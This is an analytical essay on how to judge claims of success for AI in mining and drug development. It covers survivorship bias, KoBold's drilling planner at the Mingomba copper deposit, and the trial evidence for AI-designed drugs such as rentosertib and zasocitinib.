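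### A hundred firms without skill

Clients' bad experiences are even harder to trace than a company's own. In The Northern Miner's *AI's application still clouded by hype*, Sebastian Goodfellow, whose company sells AI software for describing drill core, says many mining companies "got burned" around 2016 by AI products that didn't deliver, but he names none of them. Good drill results, by contrast, tend to be reported in the press along with the software's name.

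A simple calculation shows how much this can distort the record. Suppose 100 firms each drill eight holes, and every hole has a 12.5% chance of success, the rate Earth AI gave for its first eight. None of the firms has any special skill. The chance that a firm gets exactly k hits is

P(k) = C(8, k) × 0.125ᵏ × 0.875⁸⁻ᵏ

where C(8, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the eight holes. On average, 34 firms get no hits, 39 get one, 20 get two, and about seven get three or more. Now suppose that the less successful firms close or change their names.

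| Firms that remain visible | Number | Their combined hit rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 100 | 12.5% |
| Those with at least one hit | 66 | 19% |
| Those with at least two | 26 | 29% |
| Those with at least three | 7 | 40% |

Each firm in the last row can truthfully report a hit rate at least three times the true one. There is also a two in three chance that at least one firm gets four or more hits and can advertise a rate of 50% or better. If the seven firms each drilled another eight holes, they would average one hit each, the same as the other firms.

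Suppose instead that ten of the 100 firms really are twice as good, with a 25% chance per hole. About three of these ten will get three or more hits, and so will about six of the other 90. A firm with that many hits has a 35% chance of being skilled, compared with 10% for a firm picked at random, but it is still probably just lucky. One skilled firm in ten will get no hits, and if it runs out of money and closes, its method will look like a failure.

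Luck also accounts for much of the difference between oil companies. If every Mexican well had the same chance of success, gaps at least as large as those between Pemex, the small local companies and the international ones would still appear nearly 40% of the time. At the overall success rate of 58%, a company that drills two wells would report either 0% or 100% about half the time. The companies may still differ in skill, but these figures can't be used to rank them.

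### Discoveries nobody has counted yet

Survivorship bias makes AI exploration look better than it is, but delays in recognizing discoveries can make it look worse. A deposit enters the statistics only after a company has drilled enough to estimate its size and reported it. Schodde, who runs MinEx Consulting, counted 93 discoveries in Australia from 2004 to 2013 and estimated that explorers had made about 30 more that weren't yet on record. Including them lowers the average cost of a discovery from A$157 million to A$120 million.

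The gap is largest for the latest years. If all 30 missing discoveries dated from the second half of the decade, and explorers made discoveries at a steady rate, the records for those five years would be only about half complete. Most AI exploration companies are young, so much of their record falls in years that are still undercounted. Comparing their recognized discoveries to date with the industry's long-run average would be unfair to them. A fairer comparison would use industry figures for the same years, with the same adjustment or none on both sides. But a company that compares its own early announcements with the industry's delayed count, as Earth AI did, looks better because of the delay.

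MinEx's adjustment can't correct the record of a single company, because it estimates how many discoveries are missing and not who made them. It also assumes that recognition takes about as long as it used to. If AI companies drill out their finds faster than earlier explorers did, fewer of their discoveries will be missing, and the adjustment will overstate their total.

### A dated register of targets

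A public register of targets could fix some of these problems. Before drilling, a company would file the location of each target, the metal and depth it expected, its estimated chance of success and the result that would count as success. Drug developers already register clinical trials in advance. Explorers have more reason to object, because a rival who saw the list could apply for the ground first. But the company could give the list to a government agency in confidence, as Norwegian oil companies do with their forecasts. Or it could publish only a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the file that would reveal any later change.

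The main benefit is that the list would outlast the company. In the example with 100 firms, eight holes are too few to judge each firm's skill well, but the register would hold 800 results. If those holes are independent, the margin of error on a 12.5% hit rate is about 2.3 percentage points either way. The register could therefore show whether AI targeting beats ordinary exploration on average, even if it couldn't identify the best firm. It would also record the predicted metal in advance, so that a gold deposit at Abbotts North couldn't count as a success for a lithium prediction.

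Companies could still game the register. One could file ten different lists and reveal only the best, so the agency would have to open every list on a set date. A company could also mark a large circle around an old goldfield and be nearly certain to hit something, so the agency could score a contour map of known deposits on the same ground for comparison. If joining were voluntary, the companies most confident in their methods would probably be the ones to sign up, which would bring back a form of the selection that the register is meant to remove.

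A register of predictions is also little use without the results. Western Australia has a public database of drill holes, but Schodde estimated that it covered only about half the drilling between 1977 and 2013, partly because recent holes were still confidential. Targets that nobody drills would have no result.

The state could start by requiring a forecast from every company that takes a grant towards drilling costs, whether or not the company uses AI, and publishing it with the results. It offered SensOre a grant of up to A$200,000 for the first hole at Moonera and has awarded the renamed company up to A$180,000 for its current gold project. The published forecasts would cover only projects good enough to win a grant, but they would include a comparison group of ordinary explorers, which SensOre's and GoldSpot's filings lack.

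## The Mingomba copper deposit: what AI-planned drilling can be credited with

Logged forecasts would also make it easier to judge the best-known success in AI exploration. KoBold Metals, a Silicon Valley company whose backers include Bill Gates and Jeff Bezos, is developing Mingomba, a copper deposit more than a kilometer underground in northern Zambia. The deposit undoubtedly holds a lot of copper, but it is much less clear how much KoBold's software has contributed to the project's progress. Earlier owners had already found the copper but lacked the money to develop it.

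### What earlier owners knew

In 2013 the Mingomba deposit belonged to the South African company African Rainbow Minerals (ARM) and its partner Vale. They called it the Lubambe extension area, after their mine six kilometers to the north, and planned to finish a feasibility study that year, according to Engineering News' *Feasibility study to be completed by year-end*. Engineering News' *'Promising' copper growth in offing* reports that ARM already had a signed-off resource of 105 million tons of ore. EMR Capital, an Australian investor, later bought a majority stake for $100 million and planned a feasibility study for a second mine in the same licence area, according to Engineering News' *EMR Capital plans to double output at Zambia's Lubambe copper mine*. The resource estimate more than doubled from ARM's figure before KoBold arrived.

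| Date of estimate | Ore (million tons) | Copper grade | Copper in the ground (million tons) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2013 | 105 | 3.66% | 3.8 |
| Before 2019 | 206 | 3.69% | 7.6 |
| November 2020 | 235 | 3.65% | 8.6 |
| December 2022, quoted by KoBold | 247 | 3.64% | 9.0 |

The 2020 figure comes from Engineering News' *Lubambe extension project, Zambia*. The figure before it comes from a weaker source, *Refresher* (2024), a geological summary reposted on an investors' forum. *Refresher* also reports that four deep holes drilled in 2019 and 2020, well beyond the earlier ones, added another 41 million tons at 4.33%. The tonnages add up to KoBold's 247 million, but the combined grade would be 3.8%, not 3.64%, so the summary may mix estimates made in different ways.

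In December 2022 KoBold agreed to invest $150 million. It took 52% of Mingomba, according to Mining Technology, and later held 80%. ZCCM-IH, an investment company controlled by the Zambian government, owns the other 20%. Only $35 million of the investment was for exploring Mingomba. The rest went to the existing mine's debts and operations, according to ZCCM-IH's *Lubambe Copper Mines Limited Extract from 2023 Annual Report*.

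In February 2024, KoBold's president, Josh Goldman, publicly compared Mingomba in size and grade to Kakula, a very rich mine across the border in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Canadian Mining Journal's *Gates, Bezos-backed KoBold says Zambia copper find largest in a decade* noted that the company still had to update its resource estimate. ZCCM-IH's *Provisional Abridged Unaudited Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* (2026) reported a total of 147,275 meters drilled since 2023 and said the new estimate would be published by the third quarter of 2026. Neither company appears to have published it by early December.

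Zambia's president officially launched the sinking of the shaft at Mingomba on 29 April 2026, according to ZCCM-IH (2026), although the company's June filing still described preparations for it. KoBold plans to produce more than 300,000 tons of copper a year. At that rate, the nine million tons of copper on record in 2022 would last about 30 years, before losses in mining and processing. The estimate KoBold inherited was therefore already large enough for the planned mine.

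### Finding it, finding it richer, or needing fewer holes

Press accounts tend to merge three claims: that KoBold found the deposit, that it showed the deposit was richer than anyone thought, and that it worked out the deposit's shape and content with fewer drill holes. Mining Weekly's *KoBold starts work on Zambian copper mine* (2026) says KoBold discovered a "previously unknown" resource after it acquired the project. Krishnan, in the trade magazine Skillings, acknowledges that people had long known about copper there but still credits AI with identifying the ore body.

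KoBold didn't find the deposit. Its own figure of 247 million tons in December 2022 came from drilling that other companies had done.

The second claim is more plausible. In an interview with Mining For Zambia before the 2024 announcement, Goldman said the average grade was 3.6% but some parts were above 5%. Caers, whose Stanford research group worked on the project, says the team re-analyzed the old drilling and proposed hypotheses that included a higher-grade part than anyone had considered. If the new drilling confirmed this, the finding is a real contribution and could greatly affect where KoBold puts the shaft.

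But the public figures can't show how much richer the deposit is, because the reported grade depends on the cut-off, the lowest grade that counts as ore. The 2020 estimate used 2%. If the 247 million tons consisted of 60 million at 5.5% and 187 million at about 3%, a company could increase the reported grade from 3.64% to 5.5% by raising the cut-off to exclude the second part, without finding any more copper. A fair comparison needs the old and new tonnages at the same cut-off. It should also allow for the four holes from 2019 and 2020, which had already indicated richer ore at depth.

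KoBold's drilling software bears most directly on the third claim, and the savings could be large. Goldman told Mining For Zambia that one hole takes about three months and costs about a million dollars. If the holes average 1,500 meters, KoBold has drilled the equivalent of about 98, for roughly $100 million. Suppose a conventional program would have needed twice as many. The extra 98 would have cost another $100 million and kept the project's 11 rigs busy for more than two years. But KoBold hasn't published an estimate of how many holes a conventional program would have needed. InvestMETS's *New investors take KoBold backing to $1b* reports that the company gives detailed updates on its social programs but little technical information.

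### How the planner chooses a hole

The method is public, even though the Mingomba results aren't. *Intelligent prospector v2.0* (Mern, Corso and colleagues, 2024) treats drilling as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a mathematical description of a series of decisions by someone who can see only part of the situation. Each hole costs money and may reveal information that helps with the next choice. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present situation and the action, not on how the situation arose.

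At a copper deposit, the hidden situation is the thickness and grade of the ore everywhere underground. The actions are to drill at a particular place, give up, or commit to a mine. Drilling reveals the thickness and grade at one point. The reward is the value of the ore minus the cost of drilling and mining.

Geologists first propose several hypotheses to explain the deposit. Mern and colleagues' example has four, which combine one or two grabens (blocks of ground that dropped between faults, where the ore layer is thicker) with one or two zones where copper-bearing fluids raised the grade. The hypotheses don't specify where the grabens or zones are. The software assigns each hypothesis a probability and generates many possible maps under each. Together, these weighted maps form the software's "belief", a probability distribution over everything that might be underground.

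The software then looks for the hole with the highest expected value, which may not be the one most likely to hit copper. Suppose a mine would make $500 million if the rich ore extends to the east, which has a 30% chance, and lose $300 million if it doesn't. Building the mine now would lose $60 million on average, so the company should walk away. If one hole in the east could settle the question, the company would build only when the answer was yes:

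value of the hole = 0.3 × $500 million − $1 million = $149 million

A hole in the middle of the known ore would almost certainly hit copper, but it wouldn't change the decision, so it would waste $1 million. The better hole has a 70% chance of missing, so hit rate is a poor way to judge this kind of planner.

Goldman describes KoBold's approach as drilling where uncertainty is highest. That is nearly the same rule, but drilling a very uncertain patch is useless if no result there could affect the mine.

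Looking several holes ahead is much harder. The maps in the test had 1,024 cells, so if any cell could be a drill site, there would be about a billion possible sequences of three holes. The software avoids checking them all by working with a sample of maps, grouping possible drill results, and concentrating on the beliefs that good choices are likely to produce. It replans after every hole.

Each result updates the belief by Bayes' rule. Say that one graben and two grabens start out equally likely, and a distant hole hits thick ore. If that had a 40% chance with two grabens and a 10% chance with one, then

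chance of two grabens = (0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 80%

Bayes' rule only divides probability among the hypotheses on the list. If they are all wrong, the software will still rate one of them as the most likely, and with enough holes it can give that one a probability near 100%. A low probability for the drilling results doesn't by itself show that the list is wrong, because that probability shrinks with every hole even under the right hypothesis. If each result has a 10% chance, ten of them together have a chance of one in ten billion.

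Mern and colleagues therefore add a null hypothesis, in which thickness and grade have a realistic range of values but vary at random from place to place. Geology isn't random, so this hypothesis is certainly wrong. If it predicts the drilling results better than the geologists' hypotheses do, those must be wrong too. In one example, two of the three incorrect hypotheses did worse than the null after two holes and the third after seven, while the correct one continued to do better. If all the geologists' hypotheses fail this test, the geologists have to propose new ones, because the software can't.

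The check will be slow to detect a hypothesis that is only partly wrong. A hypothesis that places the first graben correctly but omits the second may keep outperforming random noise until enough holes reach the area where it is wrong.

### Seventeen invented deposits

KoBold was still appraising Mingomba when the paper came out, so Mern and colleagues couldn't disclose how the planner had performed there. They tested it on 17 invented deposits, each with two grabens and two high-grade zones. For comparison, they drilled the same deposits on a regular 36-hole grid and decided whether to build a mine only after drilling the last hole.

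The planner started with all four hypotheses, including the right one. It led to the correct decision as often as the grid did, with fewer than half as many holes, and in one example it needed only nine. By Goldman's figures, drilling 18 fewer holes would save $18 million and 54 months of rig time.

Mern and colleagues then removed the correct hypothesis. In their example without the null check, the planner missed a high-grade zone and abandoned a very profitable deposit. With the check, the planner's holes ruled out all the hypotheses sooner, on average, than the grid holes, which were too far apart to rule out every one.

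That result is encouraging, but the grid was a weak baseline. It had to use all 36 holes, whereas the planner could stop early. Stopping early doesn't explain the whole gain, since Mern and colleagues also tracked the error in the estimated value of the ore hole by hole, and the planner did better on that as well. But the people who drilled the four deep holes at Mingomba in 2019 and 2020 stepped out from known ore rather than following a blind grid, and added about ten million tons of ore per hole if the forum summary is right. A better comparison would be with an experienced geologist who picks one hole at a time and can stop at any point.

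Seventeen deposits are also too few to show that the two methods are equally accurate. If each method made the right decision on 15 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy would run from 64% to 99%. Accuracy matters more than the number of holes, because wrongly deciding to build a $2.3 billion mine would cost far more than drilling 18 holes.

The simulated ground was much easier to interpret than real rock. The ore layer had an average thickness of 7.5 inside a graben and 1 outside it, in arbitrary units, with a standard deviation of 0.1. These averages are 65 standard deviations apart, so a single hole is enough to tell whether it is in a graben. Every simulated hole also reached its target, while fewer than half of the earlier holes at Mingomba did.

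### When the simulator shares the planner's assumptions

In a simulation, unlike in the field, researchers can drill the same deposit twice with different plans, and they know the right answer. They can also let the planner fail, as Mern and colleagues did when they withheld the correct hypothesis from it, and learn from a mistake that would be ruinously expensive in Zambia.

But a simulated test is too favorable if the program that creates the deposits follows the same rules as the planner. Suppose the planner assumes a correlation of 0.9 between the grades at two places 100 meters apart. After drilling one of them, it expects to have removed most of the uncertainty about the other:

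variance left = 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, or 19%

If the simulated ground really has a correlation of 0.9, the planner's errors will be as small as it expects, and it will be right to stop early. Now suppose that the correlation in the real ground is only 0.5. The planner still predicts the second grade as 0.9 times the first reading (with both measured from the average), so the variance of its error is

1 − 2 × 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.9² = 0.91, or 91%

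The hole has provided almost no information, but the planning program calculates that little uncertainty remains. It will therefore plan too few holes and greatly overstate the certainty of the result. Researchers could not detect this error by testing the program on simulated ground with a correlation of 0.9, however many deposits they generated.

Mern and colleagues' study tests one shared assumption by removing the correct hypothesis, which is a strength. But the planner and the simulator still used the same assumptions about how smoothly grade varies, how large the grabens tend to be and how accurate the measurements are. A harder test would use deposits that another team designed without telling the planner's developers the rules. A real, mined-out deposit would be better still, because thousands of closely spaced samples show what a hole at almost any point would have found.

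### Terra AI's 45%

In a more recent study, Mern, now at Terra AI, reports on a real copper deposit with complicated faulting that a company had already drilled conventionally. Terra AI's software combined drilling data from adjacent areas with several kinds of geophysical survey to produce about 1,000 possible models of the deposit, then chose holes in batches of four to reduce uncertainty about the amount of copper. With about 45% of the conventional program's drilling meters, it produced a statistically comparable resource model. The two models' volumes of low-grade ore differed by about 6%.

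The study was retrospective, since the conventional drilling was over and nobody drilled the software's plan. The published numbers are also partly synthetic, because they come from an analogous invented case that, according to Mern, keeps the relative magnitudes of the real one. The paper doesn't explain where the results came from when the software chose a place that nobody had drilled. If it could choose only among existing holes, it was picking the best of those geologists had already selected. If a model supplied the missing results, the test has the same weakness as the invented deposits.

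The 45% also depends on hindsight. Terra AI ended the software's drilling program when the resulting model matched the one from the full set of conventional holes. A company drilling a deposit for the first time wouldn't have that second model, so it wouldn't know that it could stop.

A random selection of the conventional holes would have been a useful baseline. For a simple average of independent samples, the margin of error is proportional to 1/√n, so using 45% of the holes makes it about 1.5 times as large. If the full program had a margin of 10%, a random 45% of its holes would have a margin of about 15%. Depending on how strict the test was, the random selection might also have passed as statistically comparable.

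Mern also reports that, before any new drilling, the software's middle range for the amount of copper was a third as wide as the experts' range. The narrower range is an improvement only if the true amount falls inside such ranges as often as it should. The Norwegian gas explorers' ranges failed this test. One deposit isn't enough to tell whether Terra AI's ranges are better.

### Should a company try to prove itself wrong first?

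Caers, who co-wrote the KoBold paper, thinks that companies should drill first to eliminate wrong geological hypotheses, then to measure the deposit's volume, and only then its grade. His reason is that most surveys leave much of the geology uncertain. At the Crystal Lake Gabbro, a body of rock in Ontario that may hold nickel and copper, researchers generated hundreds of underground models that all fitted the same electromagnetic survey, and the body's shape varied widely among them. A company that picks one shape and drills its most promising part won't know what to conclude from a miss. If the shape is wrong, the company's estimates of the remaining uncertainty are also wrong, and more holes of the same kind may not correct them.

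Caers combines Bayes' rule with the philosopher Karl Popper's view that scientists should try to refute theories instead of collecting support for them. Geologists propose several hypotheses and state in advance what result would rule each one out. Modelers then express the hypotheses numerically, use statistical tests to reject any that can't reproduce the existing data, and weigh the rest with Bayes' rule. This method would have made it harder for SensOre to treat weak drilling results as confirmation.

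Most of the published objections come from Caers's own account of resistance in the industry. Many explorers consider prior probabilities too subjective. Caers answers that choosing a single best estimate is just as subjective. This seems right, but it doesn't help anyone decide which prior to use. Popper's method also can't supply a better hypothesis after rejecting one.

The financial objection is harder to answer. Small companies raise money for the next hole by showing investors copper from the last one. A hole that rules out a hypothesis by hitting barren rock may be very informative and still bankrupt the company. Caers suggests that investors should fund portfolios of prospects, so that no company's survival depends on one result, but admits it isn't clear how to bring this about.

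Caers's explanation of Mingomba also conflicts somewhat with the KoBold paper. Caers says the planner was efficient because it focused on falsifying hypotheses. But Mern and colleagues write that in their test it maximized expected profit and eliminated hypotheses as a by-product. The two aims can conflict. If a company would build the same mine whether there are one or two grabens, a hole that only distinguishes between them is worth nothing. Maximizing profit seems the better rule when the company can specify its costs and payoffs reasonably well. Falsifying first is a sensible shortcut when it can't, or when it suspects that its favorite hypothesis is wrong.

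Caers's evidence that the method beat grid drilling at Mingomba is also weaker than it looks. The essay cites a 2023 paper on the first version of the planner. According to Mern and colleagues, that version assumed that geologists had already settled on the right hypothesis, so the paper can't show the benefit of eliminating wrong hypotheses.

### What would settle the question of credit

To credit the planner, we need to estimate what would have happened at Mingomba without it, and KoBold brought money as well as software. According to ZCCM-IH, EMR had tried to raise up to $100 million, partly for preliminary work on the extension. Almost any owner with enough money would have drilled more and learned more. Better drilling could also matter as much as better planning. If the share of holes that reach the ore rose from 45% to 90%, the project would need half as many holes for the same information,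 which is about the saving the planner achieved in simulation.

Open Zambia's *KoBold Metals Pushes Forward on Zambia's $2.5bn Mingomba Copper Mine* gives the early 2030s as the target for first production. Miners will then learn whether the ore is as thick and rich as the resource model predicts, at least in the parts they dig first. Total output will be a poor measure of the geology because it also depends on mining conditions and operations. In 2023 the neighboring Lubambe mine produced 14,984 tons of copper against a budget of 22,979, and its owners had earlier struggled with weak ground and with waste rock mixing into the ore. Mingomba will be deeper, in a district with some of the wettest underground mines in the world. Even a very successful mine wouldn't show how many drill holes a different planner would have needed to design it.

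Checking KoBold's forecasts could provide an answer much sooner than counting discoveries, because every completed hole tests a forecast whether or not it hits ore. Goldman says that KoBold predicts what lies in undrilled places before it chooses where to drill, so the company may already have the records needed. If it logged a range for thickness and grade before each hole, an auditor could check how often the results fell inside that range. With 98 independent holes, the share of results inside an 80% range would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way.

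Evaluators would need to compare the AI's forecasts with those of another method, such as kriging, for the same holes, because the AI planner tends to choose places where the ground is hard to predict. Its average error could therefore be larger than that of a geologist who drills beside known ore, even if the planner's model of the deposit is better.

Accurate forecasts would show that KoBold understands the deposit, but not that it chose the right holes. To test the choice, KoBold could give independent geologists the data from 2022, let them plan their own drilling program, and reveal each result only after they had picked the hole. The auditor would then count how many holes each plan needed to get close to the latest resource model. This test would have a selective labels problem, because KoBold has chosen the drill sites since 2023 and the geologists would get no credit for picking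 a good hole where KoBold hadn't drilled.

KoBold could avoid this in new drilling by dividing the remaining ground into similar blocks, drawing lots to decide whether the planner or the geologists choose the holes in each, and comparing how quickly the forecasts improve. The test wouldn't need a separate drilling budget, because the holes from both plans would go into the same resource estimate.

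## AI-designed drugs: whether early trial results predict final ones

Drug companies already use lotteries like the one that could test KoBold's planner. In a randomized trial, they randomly assign patients to get either a new drug or a placebo or older treatment, which shows what would have happened without the new drug. Exploration records almost never include such a comparison. But a trial shows only whether one drug works. To find out whether AI leads to better drugs, evaluators have to compare success rates across many drugs, as they do with drill holes.

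### From molecule to approval

A drug project usually starts with a target, often a protein that seems to drive a disease. Chemists look for a molecule that acts on it and test the best candidates in cells and animals. AI can help with either step. If regulators agree, the company then runs three phases of trials in people. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* gives these figures from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA):

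| Phase | People | Main question | Length | Drugs that move on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Is it safe, and at what dose? | Several months | 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Does it seem to work? | Several months to 2 years | 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | Does it work better than the alternative? | 1 to 4 years | 25% to 30% |

After phase 3 the company applies for approval. Multiplying the three percentages gives about 6%, which fits the statement in MedCity News (2023) that more than 90% of drugs fail in trials. However, an older FDA guide gives the same three numbers as shares of all the drugs that entered phase 1. If the older guide is right, 47% of drugs that start phase 2 pass it, and at least three quarters of those that start phase 3 pass that phase.

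The trials take much longer than the table suggests, because companies also have to plan each one, recruit patients and analyze the results. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an average of 10.8 years for the three phases of cancer trials, at a cost of $671 million including failures and the cost of capital. AI mostly speeds up the work before trials. Insilico Medicine (2026), which designs drugs with AI, says it takes 12 to 18 months to choose a candidate, compared with the usual 2.5 to 4 years. The trials aren't getting faster, and IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reports that the gaps between them grew by three months. If a model started work on a cancer drug today, the final trial results would typically arrive in the late 2030s, long after its developers had replaced the model.

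### Twenty-four drugs in phase 1, ten in phase 2

Evaluators have therefore looked at how AI drugs do in the early phases. Jayatunga and colleagues made the best-known count in 2024. According to the summary in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, it covers 75 molecules that had entered trials since 2015, all from biotechnology companies built around AI. The count used a broad definition of "AI-discovered", under which AI could have found the target, designed the molecule or vaccine, or suggested a new use for an existing drug.

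| Phase | Successes by the end of 2023 | Rate | 95% range | Historical rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 21 of 24 | 88% | 68% to 97% | 40% to 65% |
| 2 | 4 of 10 | 40% | 12% to 74% | 30% to 40% |

The phase 1 result is impressive, but how impressive depends on the pass rate assumed for ordinary drugs. If half of them pass phase 1, the chance that at least 21 of 24 would pass is about 1 in 7,000. The chance rises to 1 in 75 at a pass rate of 65%, the top of the historical range, and to 1 in 24 at the FDA's figure of 70%.

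The 24 drugs may also have been easier than average to get through phase 1. Before 2020, most of the AI drugs in trials were existing drugs with a proposed new use, and the drugs that entered trials that early had the most time to finish phase 1 by 2023. A drug that people have already taken is less likely to turn out unsafe.

The success rate of AI-designed drugs also depends on how success is defined. DSP-1181, an early AI-designed drug for obsessive-compulsive disorder, had a favorable safety profile in phase 1, but its developer dropped it, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery*. It would count as a success if the measure were safety, but not if the measure were advancing to the next phase. Historical rates usually count drugs that advanced, so evaluators have to count AI drugs the same way.

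*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* attributes the difference between the two phases to what each one tests. Phase 1 mainly tests the molecule, including whether it is safe and how the body absorbs and clears it, while Phase 2 tests whether acting on the target helps patients. On this view, AI has become good at designing molecules but not yet at choosing targets. Bender and colleagues, cited in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, doubt that even AI's skill at designing molecules is established, because most AI projects pursue well-known biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. Comparing AI-designed drugs with other drugs for the same targets would help settle this.

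A newer count found a lower phase 1 success rate but has a better baseline. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that 75% of AI-enabled projects at small companies succeeded in phase 1 over the latest three years, well above the rate at similar companies without AI. The two groups did about equally well in phase 2. Roland calls the sample relatively small but doesn't give its size. The lower rate doesn't mean that AI drugs are getting worse, since a true rate of 75% would produce at least the earlier count's 21 successes in 24 about one time in nine.

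Roland argues that if AI were merely getting weak drugs through phase 1, more of them would fail in phase 2. The logic is sound, but checking whether more do fail takes a lot of data. Suppose 50 of 100 ordinary drugs pass phase 1 and 40% of those pass phase 2, so 20 reach phase 3. If 75 of 100 AI drugs pass phase 1 and the same 40% pass phase 2, 30 reach phase 3. But if only 27% of the AI drugs pass phase 2, about 20 reach phase 3 and the gain disappears. By the formula used earlier for drill holes, distinguishing 27% from 40% takes about 190 drugs in each group. Jayatunga and colleagues had data on ten AI drugs.

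Khairil, Koay and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Drug Discovery*, conclude instead that AI drugs' overall chance of approval remains at the industry's usual 8% to 12%. That also goes beyond the evidence. As of October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI, no AI-discovered drug had full FDA approval, and most of those in trials hadn't had time to get it.

### Two leading candidates

The AI-designed drug closest to approval is zasocitinib, a pill for plaque psoriasis, which causes scaly patches on the skin. The drug company Takeda compared it with deucravacitinib, a pill already on sale that blocks the same protein, TYK2. After 16 weeks, 36.5% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, compared with 13.9% of those on deucravacitinib, according to the trial's principal investigator, Stein Gold (2026), in *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data*. Takeda's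 phase 3 results cover nearly 3,000 patients, and the FDA should decide by mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

This is strong evidence that the drug works but much weaker evidence that AI improves drug design. Deucravacitinib had already shown that blocking TYK2 treats psoriasis, so zasocitinib's developers needed only a better molecule for the same target. Nimbus discovered zasocitinib by combining machine learning with physics-based simulation, and AIAIAI.FYI notes that people dispute whether zasocitinib counts as an AI drug.

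Rentosertib tests AI's choices much more fully. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs. Insilico used one AI system to rank possible targets, which led it to TNIK, a protein that researchers had rarely considered for this disease. It used another to generate molecules that block TNIK. People still did much of the work. Insilico's chemists make and test 60 to 200 molecules for a typical project, and *Computer-aided drug discovery* stresses that AI-assisted drugs have reached trials only after extensive chemistry and laboratory testing.

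In its phase 2a trial, Insilico randomly assigned 71 patients in China to a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks. The trial mainly tested safety, and side effects were about equally common in every group. It also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a patient can blow out after a full breath. This rose by an average of 98.4 milliliters in patients who took 60 milligrams once a day and fell by an average of 20.3 milliliters in those on the placebo.

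The gap of 119 milliliters is promising but very uncertain, because each group had only about 18 patients. The published 95% ranges are 11 to 186 for the drug and −116 to 76 for the placebo. Combining them gives a range of roughly −11 to 248 for the gap, which just includes zero.

The 98.4-milliliter result is also the best of three schedules, so it is subject to the optimizer's curse: the best of several noisy results tends to overstate the true effect. Each group's average has a standard error of about 45 milliliters. If all three schedules worked equally well, the best result would exceed the true value by an average of 0.85 × 45, or about 38 milliliters, by luck. Insilico reports that the benefit grew with the dose, but the daily dose alone doesn't explain why this group did best, because another group took the same 60 milligrams a day, split into two doses.

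In September, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first patient in a larger, phase 3 trial. The company plans to enroll 320 patients and treat them for 52 weeks. According to Respiratory Therapy, the main measure is again lung capacity, this time its annual rate of decline.

### When an early measure can replace the final one

Patients with this disease typically live two to four years after diagnosis, so they need a drug that gives them more time. Lung capacity is a surrogate outcome, an early measurement used in place of survival. Developers use it because survival trials have to be far larger. If a drug cut deaths over a year from 10% to 7%, a trial would need about 1,350 patients in each group to detect the difference reliably, and Insilico plans to enroll only 320 in total.

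In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out what a surrogate must do to replace the final outcome. Once doctors know how a patient did on the early measure, knowing which treatment the patient got should tell them nothing more about the final outcome:

P(final outcome | early measure, treatment) = P(final outcome | early measure)

The early measure also has to predict the final outcome. Suppose two patients have the same lung capacity after a year, one on rentosertib and one on the placebo. If lung capacity meets Prentice's criterion, they have the same chance of surviving. Lung capacity would fail the criterion if the drug protected the lungs but damaged the heart, because patients on the drug would die more often than placebo patients with the same lung capacity.

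The criterion is very demanding, since the drug's whole effect on survival has to pass through the early measure. It is also hard to confirm, because researchers need survival data to check it, and a small trial can easily miss an effect on survival that bypasses the early measure.

### The heart drugs that worked on the wrong measure

The best-known failure of a surrogate came in the same year. People who have many extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed those beats, and doctors were already prescribing them, expecting them to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether they did.

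The researchers first gave patients the drugs to see whether the extra beats went away. If they did, the researchers randomly assigned the patient to stay on the drug or switch to a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo (3.5%).

The drugs had succeeded in every one of those patients, as judged by the surrogate. The extra beats were a sign of danger, but suppressing them didn't remove the danger, and the drugs could also cause fatal heart rhythms. A larger study of untreated patients would only have confirmed that extra beats predict death. Researchers discovered the error when they randomized the treatment and counted deaths.

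### Checking a surrogate across trials

Statisticians therefore also check surrogates across many past trials, which they call trial-level validation. For each trial they calculate the treatment's effect on the early measure and its effect on the final outcome. Each trial is one point on a graph, and they fit a line:

effect on final outcome = a + b × effect on early measure

The early effect in a new trial is a good guide to the final one only if earlier trials, plotted by their early and final effects, lie close to a sloping line. This is true even when the early measure is excellent at predicting which patients will die.

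The line also shows how large an early effect must be to predict a survival benefit with confidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every 100 milliliters of lung capacity saved corresponds to three fewer deaths a year per 100 patients, and that predictions for a new trial have a margin of error of three deaths. A drug would then have to save more than 100 milliliters. Rentosertib's estimated 119 milliliters would exceed that, but the range around the estimate starts below zero.

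This method needs many trials that measured both outcomes, and few lung-fibrosis trials have been large enough to measure survival well. It also assumes that the new drug resembles the old ones. No earlier drug for the disease worked by blocking TNIK, so past trials can't show whether doing so affects survival in ways that lung capacity doesn't reflect. This is a particular problem for AI, because the more original its choice of target, the less useful older drugs are for interpreting an early result. Zasocitinib largely avoids the problem because clear skin is what patients want from the drug, although rare harms may take longer than 16 weeks to appear.

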